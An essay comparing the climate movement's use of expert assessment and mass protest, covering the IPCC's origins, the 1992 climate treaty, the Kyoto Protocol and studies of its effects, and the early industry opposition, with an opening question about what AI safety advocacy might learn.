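# Climate advocacy's shift from expert consensus to mass protest, and whether AI safety will follow

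## Two ways to seek action on a slow danger

For about twenty years from the late 1980s, climate advocates tried to get governments and companies to limit global warming mainly through scientific assessments, treaty talks and bargains with legislators. After that a growing part of the movement turned to public protest, and in 2018 and 2019 millions of people joined marches and school strikes. Advocates of AI safety, who want to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, also began with expert reports and have recently held their first street protests. How much they can learn from the climate movement depends on what each of its two methods achieved, which is hard to establish.

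Climate change would be a hard problem for almost any political system, even with perfect science. Carbon dioxide accumulates, and some of the gas from the first coal of the Industrial Revolution is still in the air, as Thomas Hale, a political scientist at Oxford, pointed out to Maertens (2024) in *Governing long problems*. A year of slightly lower emissions therefore still adds to the total. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* puts this year's concentration at 427.7 parts per million, 54% above the pre-industrial level. It estimates that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes, less than four years' worth, before warming reaches 1.5°C. Much of the harm arrives decades after the emissions that cause it, but the costs of prevention arrive now. They fall on people who know they will bear them, the owners of what Colgan and Genovese (2025), in *Global Climate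 Politics after the Return of President Trump*, call "climate-forcing" assets, such as a coal mine or an oil field. Most of the people who would benefit live far away or are not yet alive. Hale calls the wishes of the unborn "shadow interests", because people who do not exist cannot vote, sue or strike, and people alive today have to guess what they would want.

All this favours whoever prefers delay. Milan (2024), in *Hale on why climate stability advocates are often confounded*, quotes a passage from Hale's book *Long Problems* about an imaginary advocate. The advocate has to take up an obscure issue that promises no quick win, persuade other groups to neglect their own urgent business for it, force it onto a crowded agenda, and then beat or buy off the opponents. Each step is easier for the opponents because they are defending something people can already see. They also need to win only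 once, while the advocate has to defend every victory for decades. Sprinz and Tørstad (2026), in *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, describe a related problem with promises: the plan for 2040 that looks best today may not look best to whoever governs in 2040, and investors can foresee this.

### Insider advocacy and mass protest

Insider advocacy means seeking change by persuading officials, legislators and companies directly, through evidence and private negotiation. It depends on access and credibility, because advocates have to get meetings and officials have to believe their figures. The number of advocates hardly matters, and a dozen trusted people may be enough. The typical product is an expert assessment, a formal review in which many specialists state what they know, how confident they are, and where they disagree. The best-known assessments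 come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body whose members are governments and whose reports are written by scientists.

Political scientists usually explain governments' willingness to listen to experts by saying that officials often do not know what they want. A minister who does not understand a problem cannot tell where the country's interest lies, and so asks somebody who does. Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to an issue of the journal *International Organization*, gave the name "epistemic community" to a network of experts whom governments consult for this reason. Its members share some values, a view of what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Suppose that fish start dying in a river that crosses four countries, and none of the ministers knows why. The chemists at the four water agencies use the same methods, suspect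 the same fertiliser and think that governments should ration it. Each minister asks a chemist, so the four delegations bring the same diagnosis and more or less the same draft treaty to the talks. The chemists influence the governments by telling each one what its interest is, without needing to overpower anyone.

The members of such a network need not be scientists. Haas said so at the outset, but Cross, reviewing twenty years of research, complained that scholars had too often assumed they must be.

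The theory works less well when a subject is politically contested. Haas himself expected the power of states to limit what experts could do. He drew on a study of British and American economic planning after the Second World War, which found that experts managed to agree only on matters well away from political conflict. Climate policy is especially hard to keep out of politics because it affects the price of fuel, food and electricity. As a remedy, scholars have proposed handing the long-term decisions to an independent body, as many countries have done by letting central banks set interest rates. Sprinz and Tørstad find that governments have delegated far less over climate than over money, and that even the European Union has never set up an autonomous climate regulator.

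Mass protest means seeking change by bringing large numbers of people into public action such as marches, strikes and blockades. It needs numbers and attention, but it doesn't need support from any official. It usually aims to move elected politicians, though often indirectly. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, describe a sequence in which protesters first win over part of the public, and politicians then respond to the public. Other routes are more direct. *A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence* (2014) argues for targeting the companies and institutions that oppose a reform, to weaken their resistance to it. Other scholars think protest works when it disrupts business so badly that conceding becomes less harmful than holding out. That is one argument for civil disobedience, which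 is open, non-violent law-breaking meant to force attention to a demand.

The disruption that gets a protest group noticed, however, can also put off the people it hopes to recruit. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, a paper on a British campaign against new oil and gas, discusses this problem, which some researchers call the activist's dilemma. Disruption can also lead to tougher protest laws. A movement that annoys the public may lose the public support it was trying to build, which is a more serious setback than the meeting an insider loses by annoying a minister.

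### Opponents and radicals

Counter-mobilisation is the organised opposition that a campaign provokes, from industry lobbying to voter revolt. In the river example, the four governments ration the fertiliser, and within a year farmers who had never belonged to any organisation have formed an association with the fertiliser dealers, hired a lobbyist and started asking candidates where they stand. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) cites earlier work in which such groups typically represent the economic interests that a movement threatens. It adds that many opponents of climate policy in the United States also object on principle to government control of land and markets.

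The best cross-national evidence suggests that organised opposition to climate action is more a response to policy than to protest. Stanford University (2025) reported on a study by Jared Furuta, Patricia Bromley and their co-workers, who used data on 164 countries going back to 1990 and identified 548 think tanks, trade associations and other groups that work against climate science or policy. Such groups now exist in 51 countries, up from 25 in 1990, and they tend to appear after a government has written environmental protection into its policies. A country's emissions per head made no difference. Countries that depend more on oil revenue were less likely to have such a group, perhaps because their governments gave it little to oppose. The researchers left out companies and did not trace funding, so the study cannot settle who paid for the opposition. But it suggests that a policy won quietly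 by insiders can provoke a backlash even without protests.

Protest can also mobilise its opponents. *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate* (2018) uses US Senate results to argue that demonstrations alert opponents that they might lose, and that opposing voters turn out when organisations on their own side present that possible loss as a threat.

The radical flank effect is the way a movement's most confrontational groups raise or lower support for its moderate groups. For example, some anglers might block the gates of the fertiliser depot while a conservation society that wants the same ration collects signatures. The effect is positive if newspaper readers decide that the society is the sensible one and sign, and negative if they dismiss both groups as cranks.

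Simpson and colleagues tested this in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate, with 2,772 participants in all. Participants read about one group whose tactics were either moderate or radical, and then about a second, moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. In the climate experiment, support for the second group averaged 73.2 when the first group's tactics were radical and 69.3 when they were moderate. The effect is small, roughly a seventh of a standard deviation. It came from radical tactics, with little sign that radical aims mattered. The researchers acknowledge that the design may exaggerate the effect, because participants read about the two groups back to back and could easily compare them, which people following the news over several months might never do.

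Evidence from actual news coverage is more mixed and doesn't support a flat claim that radicals help or that they hurt. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* covers 2,376 German articles and 225,121 reader comments about a moderate and a more radical climate group. When coverage of the radicals rose, support for the moderates briefly rose in the articles and among commenters at left-leaning outlets, but fell among commenters at right-leaning ones. The pattern disappeared over longer periods.

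### How to tell whether a campaign worked

Three questions apply to every period of the climate movement's history: what advocates attempted, what changed that would not have changed otherwise, and what reaction followed. The second causes nearly all the difficulty, because answering it requires judging what would have happened without the campaign.

Suppose 100,000 people march through the capital of one of the river countries in May to support the fertiliser ration. In June the 200-member parliament passes the ration by 104 votes to 96, and the organisers take the credit. If the party whips, who count votes in advance, already had 103 in favour in April, the law was going to pass anyway, unless some of those 103 members were about to change sides. If the whips had 97, at least seven members came round, and the march is one possible reason. Others are the second mass death of fish in late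 May and the subsidy that the minister promised to a few rural members. The organisers may even have picked May because they had heard that the vote was close, in which case the approaching vote caused the march. The order of events is the same in every case, so only evidence from before the march, or from a comparable place without one, can begin to separate these explanations.

Real cases are messier, especially when the result is emissions rather than a law. The Global Carbon Budget expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, and its researchers attribute the drop to the growth of solar and wind power and to an oil shock from the Iran conflict. Past protests may have sped up some of that growth. To show this, someone would have to establish that protests changed votes, that those votes led to subsidies, and that the subsidies led people to install more panels than they would have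 anyway as prices fell.

Few people have tried to measure how protest affects carbon emissions. Dana Fisher, a sociologist who studies activism, drafted a passage on the subject for the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions. Fisher told the climate news outlet Drilled that she was then asked for the measured effect on carbon, and that hardly any research existed. The part on youth protest ended up as two sentences, one of which is mostly a call for more studies. With so little evidence, confident claims that the protests worked or that they failed deserve suspicion.

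### Timeline, 1985 to 2026

- 1985: Scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, warn that the first half of the next century could bring greater warming than any in human history.
- 1988: The NASA scientist James Hansen tells the US Congress that warming has begun. Governments create the IPCC.
- 1989: The George C. Marshall Institute, an American think tank, issues the report from which Brulle and Aronczyk date the serious effort to discredit climate science.
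- 1992: Governments sign the UN climate treaty, the UNFCCC, in Rio de Janeiro. Its yearly conferences, the COPs, begin in 1995.
- 1997: Governments agree the Kyoto Protocol, which sets binding emission targets.
- 2009: The Copenhagen COP ends without a strong agreement. Up to 100,000 people demonstrate there, according to de Moor, De Vydt and colleagues (2020), in *New kids on the block*.
- 2015: Governments adopt the Paris Agreement, including the aim of net zero, the point at which removals of greenhouse gases balance what people add to the air.
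- 2018: Greta Thunberg, aged 15, begins a school strike outside the Swedish parliament. Extinction Rebellion, a civil disobedience group, launches in Britain.
- 2019: An estimated six million people join climate strikes during one week in September.
- 2025: The second Trump administration rolls back more than 140 US environmental rules in its first 100 days. In July, Congress passes an act that Colgan and Genovese judge to have mostly gutted the country's main climate law.
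- 2026: Fossil emissions dip, but total carbon dioxide emissions, which include deforestation and peat fires, rise to a projected 43.3 billion tonnes from 42.8 billion.

The movement's shift from experts to crowds was a change of emphasis. The two routes overlapped from early on: environmental groups lobbied at the COPs from the first one in 1995, and de Moor and colleagues date major climate protests to the same decade. This is normal for movements if Goldstone (2004) is right that they usually combine protest with other efforts to influence politics. The crowds also still looked to the experts. A central demand of the school strikers was that politicians listen to the science, which in practice handed the question of what to do back to the specialists.

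Experts continued their work alongside the protests, and some joined them. The IPCC published its report on cutting emissions on 4 April 2022. Two days later, more than 1,000 supporters of the group Scientist Rebellion protested in over 25 countries, and police in Los Angeles arrested the climate scientist Peter Kalmus and three others who had chained themselves to the doors of a JPMorgan Chase bank.

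## 1985–1992: Scientists and governments build the IPCC and the first climate treaty

In October 1985, 89 scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, to review the evidence on greenhouse gases. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), convened the meeting with the International Council of Scientific Unions, a federation of scientific bodies. In *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, Franz (1997) compared the Villach findings with earlier assessments and found very little new science, although many accounts treat the participants' warning of record warming as the moment when scientists finally agreed. The participants estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, the same range American scientists had given in 1979. The meeting's background study projected a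 somewhat slower rise in carbon dioxide than a 1981 assessment had.

The advice, however, had changed since 1980, when scientists at an earlier Villach meeting thought it premature to plan for managing carbon dioxide. In 1985 the participants told governments that energy policy could change the rate of warming, and asked the UN agencies to consider a treaty. Franz offers several explanations for the change. The participants attended as individuals, so no ministry had to clear what they signed. Better figures for other gases, such as methane, moved the expected date for the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide forward to about 2030, when many of the participants' children would still be alive. And in March 1985 governments had adopted a convention to protect the ozone layer, which made a treaty about the atmosphere look possible. Thomas Malone, who had chaired a cautious American review in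 1983 and urged Congress to show "caution not panic", told the meeting that he had reversed his position and that work on a convention should start.

### An advisory group with no money

The press took no notice of Villach, according to the American Institute of Physics history *International Cooperation* (2026). The sponsors did, and in July 1986 they set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, nominating two experts each. One of the six, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, later recalled that the group had "no money and no muscle". Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, adds that the group's members did not have to report to any government, or even to their sponsors' governing bodies. One observer compared them to private consultants. Six people also could not credibly speak for all the disciplines involved, from ocean chemistry to farm economics.

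Another member, Gordon Goodman, ran an environmental institute in Stockholm and obtained a grant from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in 1987, one in Villach and one in Bellagio, Italy. The participants proposed limiting global warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala thinks they overreached, because how much warming people should tolerate is a value judgement, and the evidence for a single worldwide threshold was still thin ten years later. The foundation money and the links with outspoken environmentalists also made it easy to suspect the group of being partisan.

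The suspicion had some basis. Michael Oppenheimer, then an atmospheric scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, belonged to a circle of scientist-advocates that also included Goodman and the ecologist George Woodwell. They wanted to draw governments into a process that would end in a treaty. Oppenheimer suggests in *How the IPCC Got Started* that the advisory group's main achievement may have been to give this circle official sponsorship. They were good at getting their findings into other people's documents. Goodman advised the Brundtland Commission, a UN inquiry into environment and development, and several observers credit him with drafting the climate passages of its 1987 report. Those passages drew almost entirely on Villach, and the publisher reprinted the report six times that year.

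### Why the United States backed a panel of governments

Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran UNEP, had just helped broker the ozone convention and wanted a similar one for climate. After Villach he wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, asking for action. American agencies could not agree on a reply. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. The department's own assessment, then under way, was competing with the international one for some of the same scientists, and Agrawala suspects that this also influenced its objection. The White House considered the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency liked the idea of a convention, but wanted governments to help settle the disputed science first.

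All of them could accept an "intergovernmental mechanism", an assessment body whose members would be states. It gave the Department of Energy its official experts and the White House a reason to wait, and it involved governments, as supporters of a treaty wanted. The Americans also wanted to stop Tolba from dominating the climate issue as he had dominated ozone, so they proposed that the WMO and UNEP run the body jointly. The WMO's executive council approved the idea in June 1987, and the IPCC held its first session in November 1988 with Bolin as chair.

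Historians disagree about what the IPCC's design was for. On one reading, which Allan's *The Emergence of Climate Change as a Global Problem* attributes to the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky, governments wanted to "reassert governmental control" over a process that UNEP and activist scientists had been driving. Oppenheimer says a State Department official later wrote to him that his circle's activities had played a significant part in the American decision. He suspects that the Reagan administration expected ordinary scientists to argue for years, and calls its support a miscalculation. The United States also chaired the working group on policy responses. Research cited in Skodvin's *Origin and Design* indicates that American officials used this position to argue that their domestic efforts were working and that nothing further was urgent.

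The other reading stresses education and trust. When a colleague complained to Bolin about the work of yet another assessment, Bolin replied that developing countries did not trust assessments that their own people had not taken part in. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who later chaired the treaty talks, believed that the panel had taught many officials about the problem, which made them more ready to negotiate.

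The control reading has the better evidence as an account of American motives, since Washington's objection was that nobody official had been in charge at Villach. Ripert's point is about the results, and it holds up fairly well there. The case for trust is more mixed. Fourteen countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attended the first plenary in 1988, and 48 attended in 1990. In 1989 the panel spent about $254,000 on travel for experts from developing countries. Even so, Brazil and Mexico distrusted the IPCC enough to press for the UN General Assembly to take over the treaty talks, which it did.

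### How scientists and governments make an IPCC report

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors, who are unpaid, assess what other scientists have found, and the work goes through these steps:

1. Governments meet in plenary and decide what the next report should cover. Working groups on the science, the impacts and the possible responses then draw up outlines.
2. Governments, international bodies and non-governmental organisations nominate authors, and the working group chairs settle the writing teams. Skodvin notes that states do not have to nominate on scientific merit alone.
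3. The teams write their chapters and meet several times to deal with comments and remove contradictions. Drafting and review together take about a year and a half to two years.
4. Outside experts review the first draft. They normally get eight weeks, and never less than six, under the rules excerpted in National Academies Press' *Appendix II*. Governments and experts then review a revised draft.
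5. Governments comment on the short summary for policymakers, and their delegates meet to approve it line by line. A sentence stays in only if no government holds out against it.
6. The long chapters behind the summary need only "acceptance". The IPCC (2018) defines this as meaning that delegates have not argued over each line but regard the text as "comprehensive, objective and balanced".

The procedure was much looser at first, and the panel had no formal rules about who should review what for the 1990 report. The physical scientists ran something like a journal's peer review, but the group on policy responses, mostly lawyers and negotiators, did not have to hold a review. The panel wrote firm rules in 1993, after lobbyists for the American fossil-fuel industry had begun to scrutinise its work. It adopted a new version in 1999 and had amended it at seven sessions by October 2013 (IPCC,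 2013). The reviews also became very large. For the 1995 report on impacts, some 700 experts from 58 countries commented on the first draft, with 20 to 60 on each chapter.

Even so, the authors largely decide what to do with the comments. A chapter in another part of the 1995 assessment valued a life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. Agrawala thinks its authors may have dismissed critical reviews. Governments refused to approve that working group's report in July 1995, the first time they had done so, which shows that governments sometimes catch a problem that expert review did not fix.

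Suppose the river countries from the previous section hold an approval session, and their chemists have written "Fertiliser is the main cause of the fish deaths." The delegate from the country with the biggest fertiliser factories asks them to add that low water in dry summers also kills fish. This is true and the chapter supports it, so the chemists agree. A downstream delegate then asks them to add that most of the fertiliser so far has come from upstream, which is also true. By evening the sentence has three clauses and is too unwieldy for newspapers to quote. But all four governments have agreed that fertiliser is the main cause, so none of them can easily tell its farmers later that foreign chemists made it up.

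In climate talks, small island states ask for stronger language about risk, while oil exporters want more about uncertainty and about gases other than carbon dioxide. Developing countries stress the past emissions of rich countries, which in turn stress the future emissions of developing countries. Agrawala sees these as different shades of the truth, with no scientific way to choose between them, so what a summary emphasizes is partly a political decision.

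The session that completed the first report, at Sundsvall in Sweden in August 1990, opened with children's choirs. It ended a day late, at four in the morning, and a British diplomat remembered most of the delegates gathering on the podium to "shout at each other". According to AIP's history, the consensus rule was intended as "a recipe for paralysis". It did not work that way, partly because nearly all the delegates were scientists, and among scientists an objection needs a credible reason. The scientists who drafted the report also had enough prestige to resist changes that would have made a sentence meaningless, and nobody wanted to be blamed for an embarrassing collapse.

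Later expert panels on AI took the IPCC as a model but did not adopt line-by-line approval by governments. That procedure is slow, and in 1994 the chairman of the treaty talks complained publicly that the IPCC could not deliver material when negotiators needed it. It also encourages caution, although governments approved the stark 2018 report on 1.5°C under the same rule. The summaries are known as negotiated texts, which has at times damaged their credibility, and opponents used the procedure in their attacks on the 1995 assessment. Agrawala suggested letting a large majority of governments approve a summary, so that one or two could not hold it up. That would be quicker, but the oil exporters would be the most likely to lose such a vote, and they could then disown the result.

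### The heat wave and the Toronto conference

In June 1988, while officials were still inviting countries to join the new panel, a severe heat wave struck the United States, and James Hansen's testimony to Congress put global warming on front pages. At the end of the month Canada hosted a conference in Toronto on the changing atmosphere. It had been planned since 1986, but the heat drew so many reporters that the organisers had to open extra press rooms. The 341 delegates included 73 physical scientists, 50 environmental activists and 50 people from industry and energy. In their statement, they called for global carbon dioxide emissions to fall to about 20% below the 1988 level by 2005.

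Franz could find little science behind that number. Delegates at the Bellagio workshop had worked out that limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade could require a cut of up to 66%. Some participants remembered the Toronto energy group calculating that efficiency could save 10% and cleaner sources another 10%. Others thought environmental groups had pushed the target through, or that it was a compromise between a 60% cut and almost none. Campaigners and some governments used the target as a yardstick for years.

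The WMO council voted for an intergovernmental assessment in June 1987, some months before the workshops and a year before the hot summer. These dates rule out the account Oppenheimer more or less gave in 1989, in which the workshops led to Toronto and Toronto led to the IPCC. The heat and the publicity may well explain why senior politicians then took an interest in the panel. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and a chemist by training, devoted part of a speech to global warming in September 1988. AIP's history, however, attributes much of the official interest to the warnings of leading scientists.

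Environmental organisations came to the subject surprisingly late. The few people from these groups who took part in the Villach process did so mainly as scientists. Climate change did not fit the simple themes the groups campaigned on, and it was awkward for those that opposed nuclear power, since nuclear plants emit very little carbon dioxide. The idea for a Climate Action Network came out of conversations at Toronto, and twenty environmentalists from Europe and the United States founded it in Hanover in 1989. The network brought more people into insider advocacy by letting scattered groups share information and agree on a strategy for the negotiations. Within two decades it had more than 360 member organisations.

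### The first report and the treaty

Some governments were already resisting emissions targets in 1989. At a ministerial conference that year in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, representatives of 66 countries discussed drafts that would have frozen emissions by 2000. The United States refused to consider any deadline, and Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union sided with it. The final declaration asked industrialised countries to stabilise their emissions "as soon as possible".

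The IPCC finished its First Assessment Report the following summer. Its scientists concluded that the world had warmed, but that natural causes might account for much of the change. They expected to need about another decade to be sure of the human contribution. If emissions continued as usual, they expected temperatures to rise by about 1°C by 2025 and 3°C before the end of the 21st century, faster than at any time in the past 10,000 years. In surveys from the early 1990s, most climate scientists rated their certainty about significant warming near the middle of a ten-point scale, but about two thirds thought governments had enough evidence to start acting.

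Treaty talks began in February 1991. A historian quoted by AIP believes the report on the physical science "seized the intellectual high ground", which made it harder for the United States and others to argue that uncertainty justified delay. The approval procedure surely helped, because American delegates had agreed to the summary themselves. But senior advisers to President George H. W. Bush also believed that cutting emissions would be very expensive, and the IPCC had much less evidence on that. Its findings on impacts and policy responses were far less certain, so their summaries had less influence.

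More than 150 states signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, and almost every country eventually joined. Its parties promised to work towards stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but did not specify that level. The treaty did require each party to cooperate on research and to publish and regularly update an inventory of its emissions, using comparable methods. It left the size of any cut to governments. Industrialised countries accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the wording did not bind them to reach it.

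Allan, summarising a history by two American officials, describes the treaty as containing no commitments. That is a little harsh, because the inventories gave later negotiators agreed numbers to debate, and the yearly conferences gave them a place to meet. But few governments responded with more than inexpensive energy-saving programmes.

In seven years, climate change had gone from specialist journals to a near-universal treaty, with hardly any pressure from protesters. How much of this would have happened without the IPCC is debatable. Ripert said that the treaty would "definitely not" have been possible without it. His view is more persuasive because he was a diplomat rather than a climate scientist, but he had also chaired one of the panel's committees. Agrawala points out that by 1985 the evidence on climate was probably as strong as the evidence on ozone had been when governments signed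 the ozone convention. On that view, a climate treaty still needed a group of willing governments. The panel helped assemble one, though some of its American backers had supported it to buy time. The ozone treaties and the summer of 1988 also made governments more willing to act.

The scientists and their allies probably deserve a good deal of credit for the treaty and its near-universal membership. Their method worked best on officials who did not yet know what their country's interest was, as Haas's theory predicts. It worked poorly on a White House that had already decided what climate policy would cost. It is impossible to know whether mass protest would have done better in 1992, because nobody had organized it on a large enough scale. By 2005, the Toronto target's deadline, global emissions were more than a third above their 1988 level.

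## 1992–2005: The Kyoto Protocol and the campaign against it

The 1992 climate treaty took effect in March 1994. By then the Clinton administration had a plan for American emissions that relied entirely on voluntary measures, but during that year officials came to think it would not be enough. They began preparing to support mandatory limits, according to *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022), a history of the main business group that opposed such limits. At the first COP, in Berlin in April 1995, the parties agreed to negotiate "quantified" limits with fixed deadlines. This decision, the Berlin Mandate, gave them until the Kyoto conference in December 1997 to finish negotiating.

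The IPCC's Second Assessment Report made it harder for governments to back out of negotiating binding limits, which they had agreed to do in Berlin eight months before it appeared. Critics had long pointed out that computer models implied about 1°C of warming over the past century, twice what thermometers had recorded. New model runs, some of them finished just in time for the report, took better account of smoke and dust pollution, which cools the planet, and produced warming close to what had been recorded. Delegates met in Madrid in November 1995 to approve the summary line by line, and spent a day and a half on its last sentences. After midnight, Bert Bolin suggested replacing "appreciable" with "discernible", and the Saudi delegate at last raised no objection. According to the approved summary, the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate".

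The treaty's parties endorsed the report in Geneva in July 1996, and the United States then backed binding limits. At Kyoto, the Americans proposed that industrial countries return gradually to their 1990 emissions, while the Europeans wanted deeper cuts. China and most other developing countries refused any limit until their economies had caught up. They could cite the 1992 treaty, which gave rich countries the greater responsibility because they had emitted most of the gas already in the air. The talks had almost broken down when the US vice president, Al Gore, flew in and pushed through a compromise.

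### Targets, allowances and credits

The Kyoto Protocol gave 38 industrialised and formerly communist countries one target each, covering six greenhouse gases. Each target limited a country's average annual emissions from 2008 to 2012 to a percentage of its 1990 emissions. Together the targets amounted to a cut of about 5%. Countries could make part of the cut abroad (Woerdman 2005, *Hot Air Trading under the Kyoto Protocol*).

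Each country with a target received allowances for the tonnes it could emit over the five years, and at the end it had to hold enough allowances or credits to cover its actual emissions. A country that ran short could buy allowances from another country with a target (emissions trading). It could also earn credits by paying for a project that cut emissions, either in another country with a target ("joint implementation") or in a developing country (the "Clean Development Mechanism"). Credits from developing countries were riskier because the host had no target. Each credit let another country emit an extra tonne, so crediting a project that would have gone ahead anyway increased total emissions.

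Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and accepted a target 8% lower. It gets 92 million allowances a year, or 460 million for the five years. Its economy grows and it emits 97 million tonnes a year, which leaves it 25 million allowances short. Cutting 25 million tonnes at home would cost €1 billion, at €40 a tonne. Instead the government pays €250 million, at €10 each, for 15 million allowances from another government and 10 million credits from projects that burn off methane at rubbish tips in developing countries. The country has met its 8% target, although its own emissions are only 3% below the 1990 level.

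Whether a cut elsewhere offsets the buyer's extra emissions depends on the seller. Russia and Ukraine had accepted targets equal to their 1990 emissions, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and much of its heavy industry collapsed. Such a country might have emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and only 65 million a year by 2008. Over five years it would have 175 million spare allowances without having done anything to cut emissions. Economists call this surplus "hot air". If the 15 million allowances in the example came from it, the buyer emitted 15 million tonnes above its own limit and nobody made a cut to offset them.

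The surplus gave Russia a reason to ratify the protocol, which could take effect only after ratification by countries responsible for 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol could not reach that threshold without Russia. Russian companies hoped to sell their spare allowances, Western European governments pressed hard, and Russia ratified in late 2004. The protocol came into force in February 2005 with 141 countries. The unsold allowances were still a problem when governments prepared for the 2009 Copenhagen conference. *Too hot to handle?*, a study by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, suggested that buyers could restrict their use of the surplus even if Russia objected.

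### What Kyoto did to emissions

Every country that stayed in the protocol met its target on paper. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, checked the final accounts of the 36 countries that took part fully. Only nine had emitted more than their targets allowed, and they covered the excess with allowances and credits. As a group, the countries beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. But hot air accounted for 2.2 billion tonnes, and generous rules for counting forests and farmland added 0.4 billion. Subtracting both leaves a shortfall of about 0.2 billion tonnes a year.

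Compliance is also weak evidence of Kyoto's effect, since a country may meet a target that it would have met anyway. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) compared 40 countries' average emissions in 1997–2000 with those in 2004–2007, after most of the countries with targets had ratified. Emissions per head rose by about 4% in countries with targets and 20% in the others. Some of this gap could have arisen because countries expecting low emissions were more willing to sign. To account for this, the paper used membership of the International Criminal Court, together with earlier population growth, to predict which countries would take on targets, and then tested whether those countries emitted less. Joining the court suggests that a country favours international agreements, but should not directly affect how much coal it burns. By this estimate, Kyoto cut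 domestic emissions by about 7% compared with what they would otherwise have been. The data stop in 2007, a year before the targets began to apply, so the estimate covers only countries' early preparations.

Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso (2015), in *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?*, also found a reduction, using data from 170 countries. But Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, argue that such results are spurious. Emissions in the countries with targets were already fairly flat before 1997, while those elsewhere were climbing. If researchers assume that both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, they attribute to Kyoto a gap that was already opening. Almer and Winkler compared each of 15 Western countries with a weighted mix of places without targets, chosen so that the mix's emissions had followed the same path as the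 country's before the treaty. In one version they used American states, which resemble European countries more closely than most developing countries do. They found no significant and lasting difference between any country and its mix. The published version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, is slightly more cautious, reporting "very little evidence" of a cut by the major emitters.

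Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a similar technique and again found an effect of 7%. Maamoun, however, measured the effect on the countries as a group, and argued in Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success* that a collective agreement should be judged collectively. Both results could be right. One country's emissions vary with the weather and the economy, which can hide a 7% effect that shows up in the average of many countries. But Maamoun's comparison still depends on finding countries without targets that resemble, say, Germany, and there are not many.

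*International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026) gives the newest and largest estimate, a reduction of about 9%. Its method accounts for countries ratifying in different years, but treats every country that ratified as if it had promised to cut emissions, which makes the figure hard to interpret. Fiji, for example, counts as affected from 1998, although the protocol set it no target. The paper finds no clear effect from the protocol's second round of targets, which covered 2013 to 2020 but came into force on the last day of 2020.

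Even a real cut at home may not reduce the world's emissions. If a Belgian steelworks closes because of Kyoto and its customers buy Chinese steel instead, Belgium's official emissions fall, but the same amount of steel is still made, perhaps with dirtier coal. Economists call this carbon leakage, and Aichele and Felbermayr found signs of it on a large scale. In countries with targets, carbon released abroad to make imported goods, net of exports, rose by about 17 percentage points relative to domestic emissions. These countries' carbon footprints, meaning the emissions caused by everything their residents consume or invest in, did not fall. Aichele and Felbermayr's companion paper, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2011), found that these countries' imports from countries without targets carried about 8% more carbon because of Kyoto.

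China joined the World Trade Organization at about the time that most countries ratified Kyoto, so Europeans might have bought more Chinese goods even without the protocol. When the economists dropped China from their sample, the rise in imported carbon was still 16 points. This only partly answers the objection, because Europe's imports from China remained in the figures. If the two groups were already on different paths, that casts doubt on the leakage estimate as well as the 7% cut, since both come from the same comparison.

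A domestic cut of a few per cent is plausible, then, but there is little evidence that Kyoto lowered world emissions, which depended more on the countries it left out. The National's *A quarter of a century on, what did the Kyoto Protocol achieve?* (2022) gives China's emissions as 3.57 billion tonnes in 1997 and 5.88 billion in 2005. That increase alone roughly equals the amount by which the Kyoto countries later beat their targets, including hot air.

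Kyoto's institutions may have mattered more than its targets. The European Union set up its own carbon market to help meet its commitment. *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2* (Bayer and Aklin, 2020) estimates that the market cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, even though permits were cheap for most of that period. The cut was 3.8% of emissions and almost half of what EU governments had promised under Kyoto. The idea came from the United States, where President George H. W. Bush had used tradable permits to reduce acid rain. European governments were still suspicious of it in 2000, when talks in The Hague collapsed partly because the Americans wanted to rely on trading and on credits for forests. The EU's market, the world's first large one for carbon, began after the United States had abandoned Kyoto.

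Emissions trading also gave governments a reason to check each other's emissions figures, because an allowance is worth money only if those figures are accurate. The 1992 treaty already required national inventories, and Kyoto made them the basis for judging whether a country had kept its commitment. The final figures for 2008–2012 were not ready until the end of 2015.

### The Global Climate Coalition

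The best-documented opponent was the Global Climate Coalition, which the National Association of Manufacturers, an American business lobby, founded in June 1989. It grew from 16 organisations to 79 in two years. Oil and gas organisations averaged only 15% of its members, though people often remember it as an oil industry group. Electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail businesses made up about 45%. The oil majors were represented from the start through their trade association, and Brulle could not establish who controlled the coalition.

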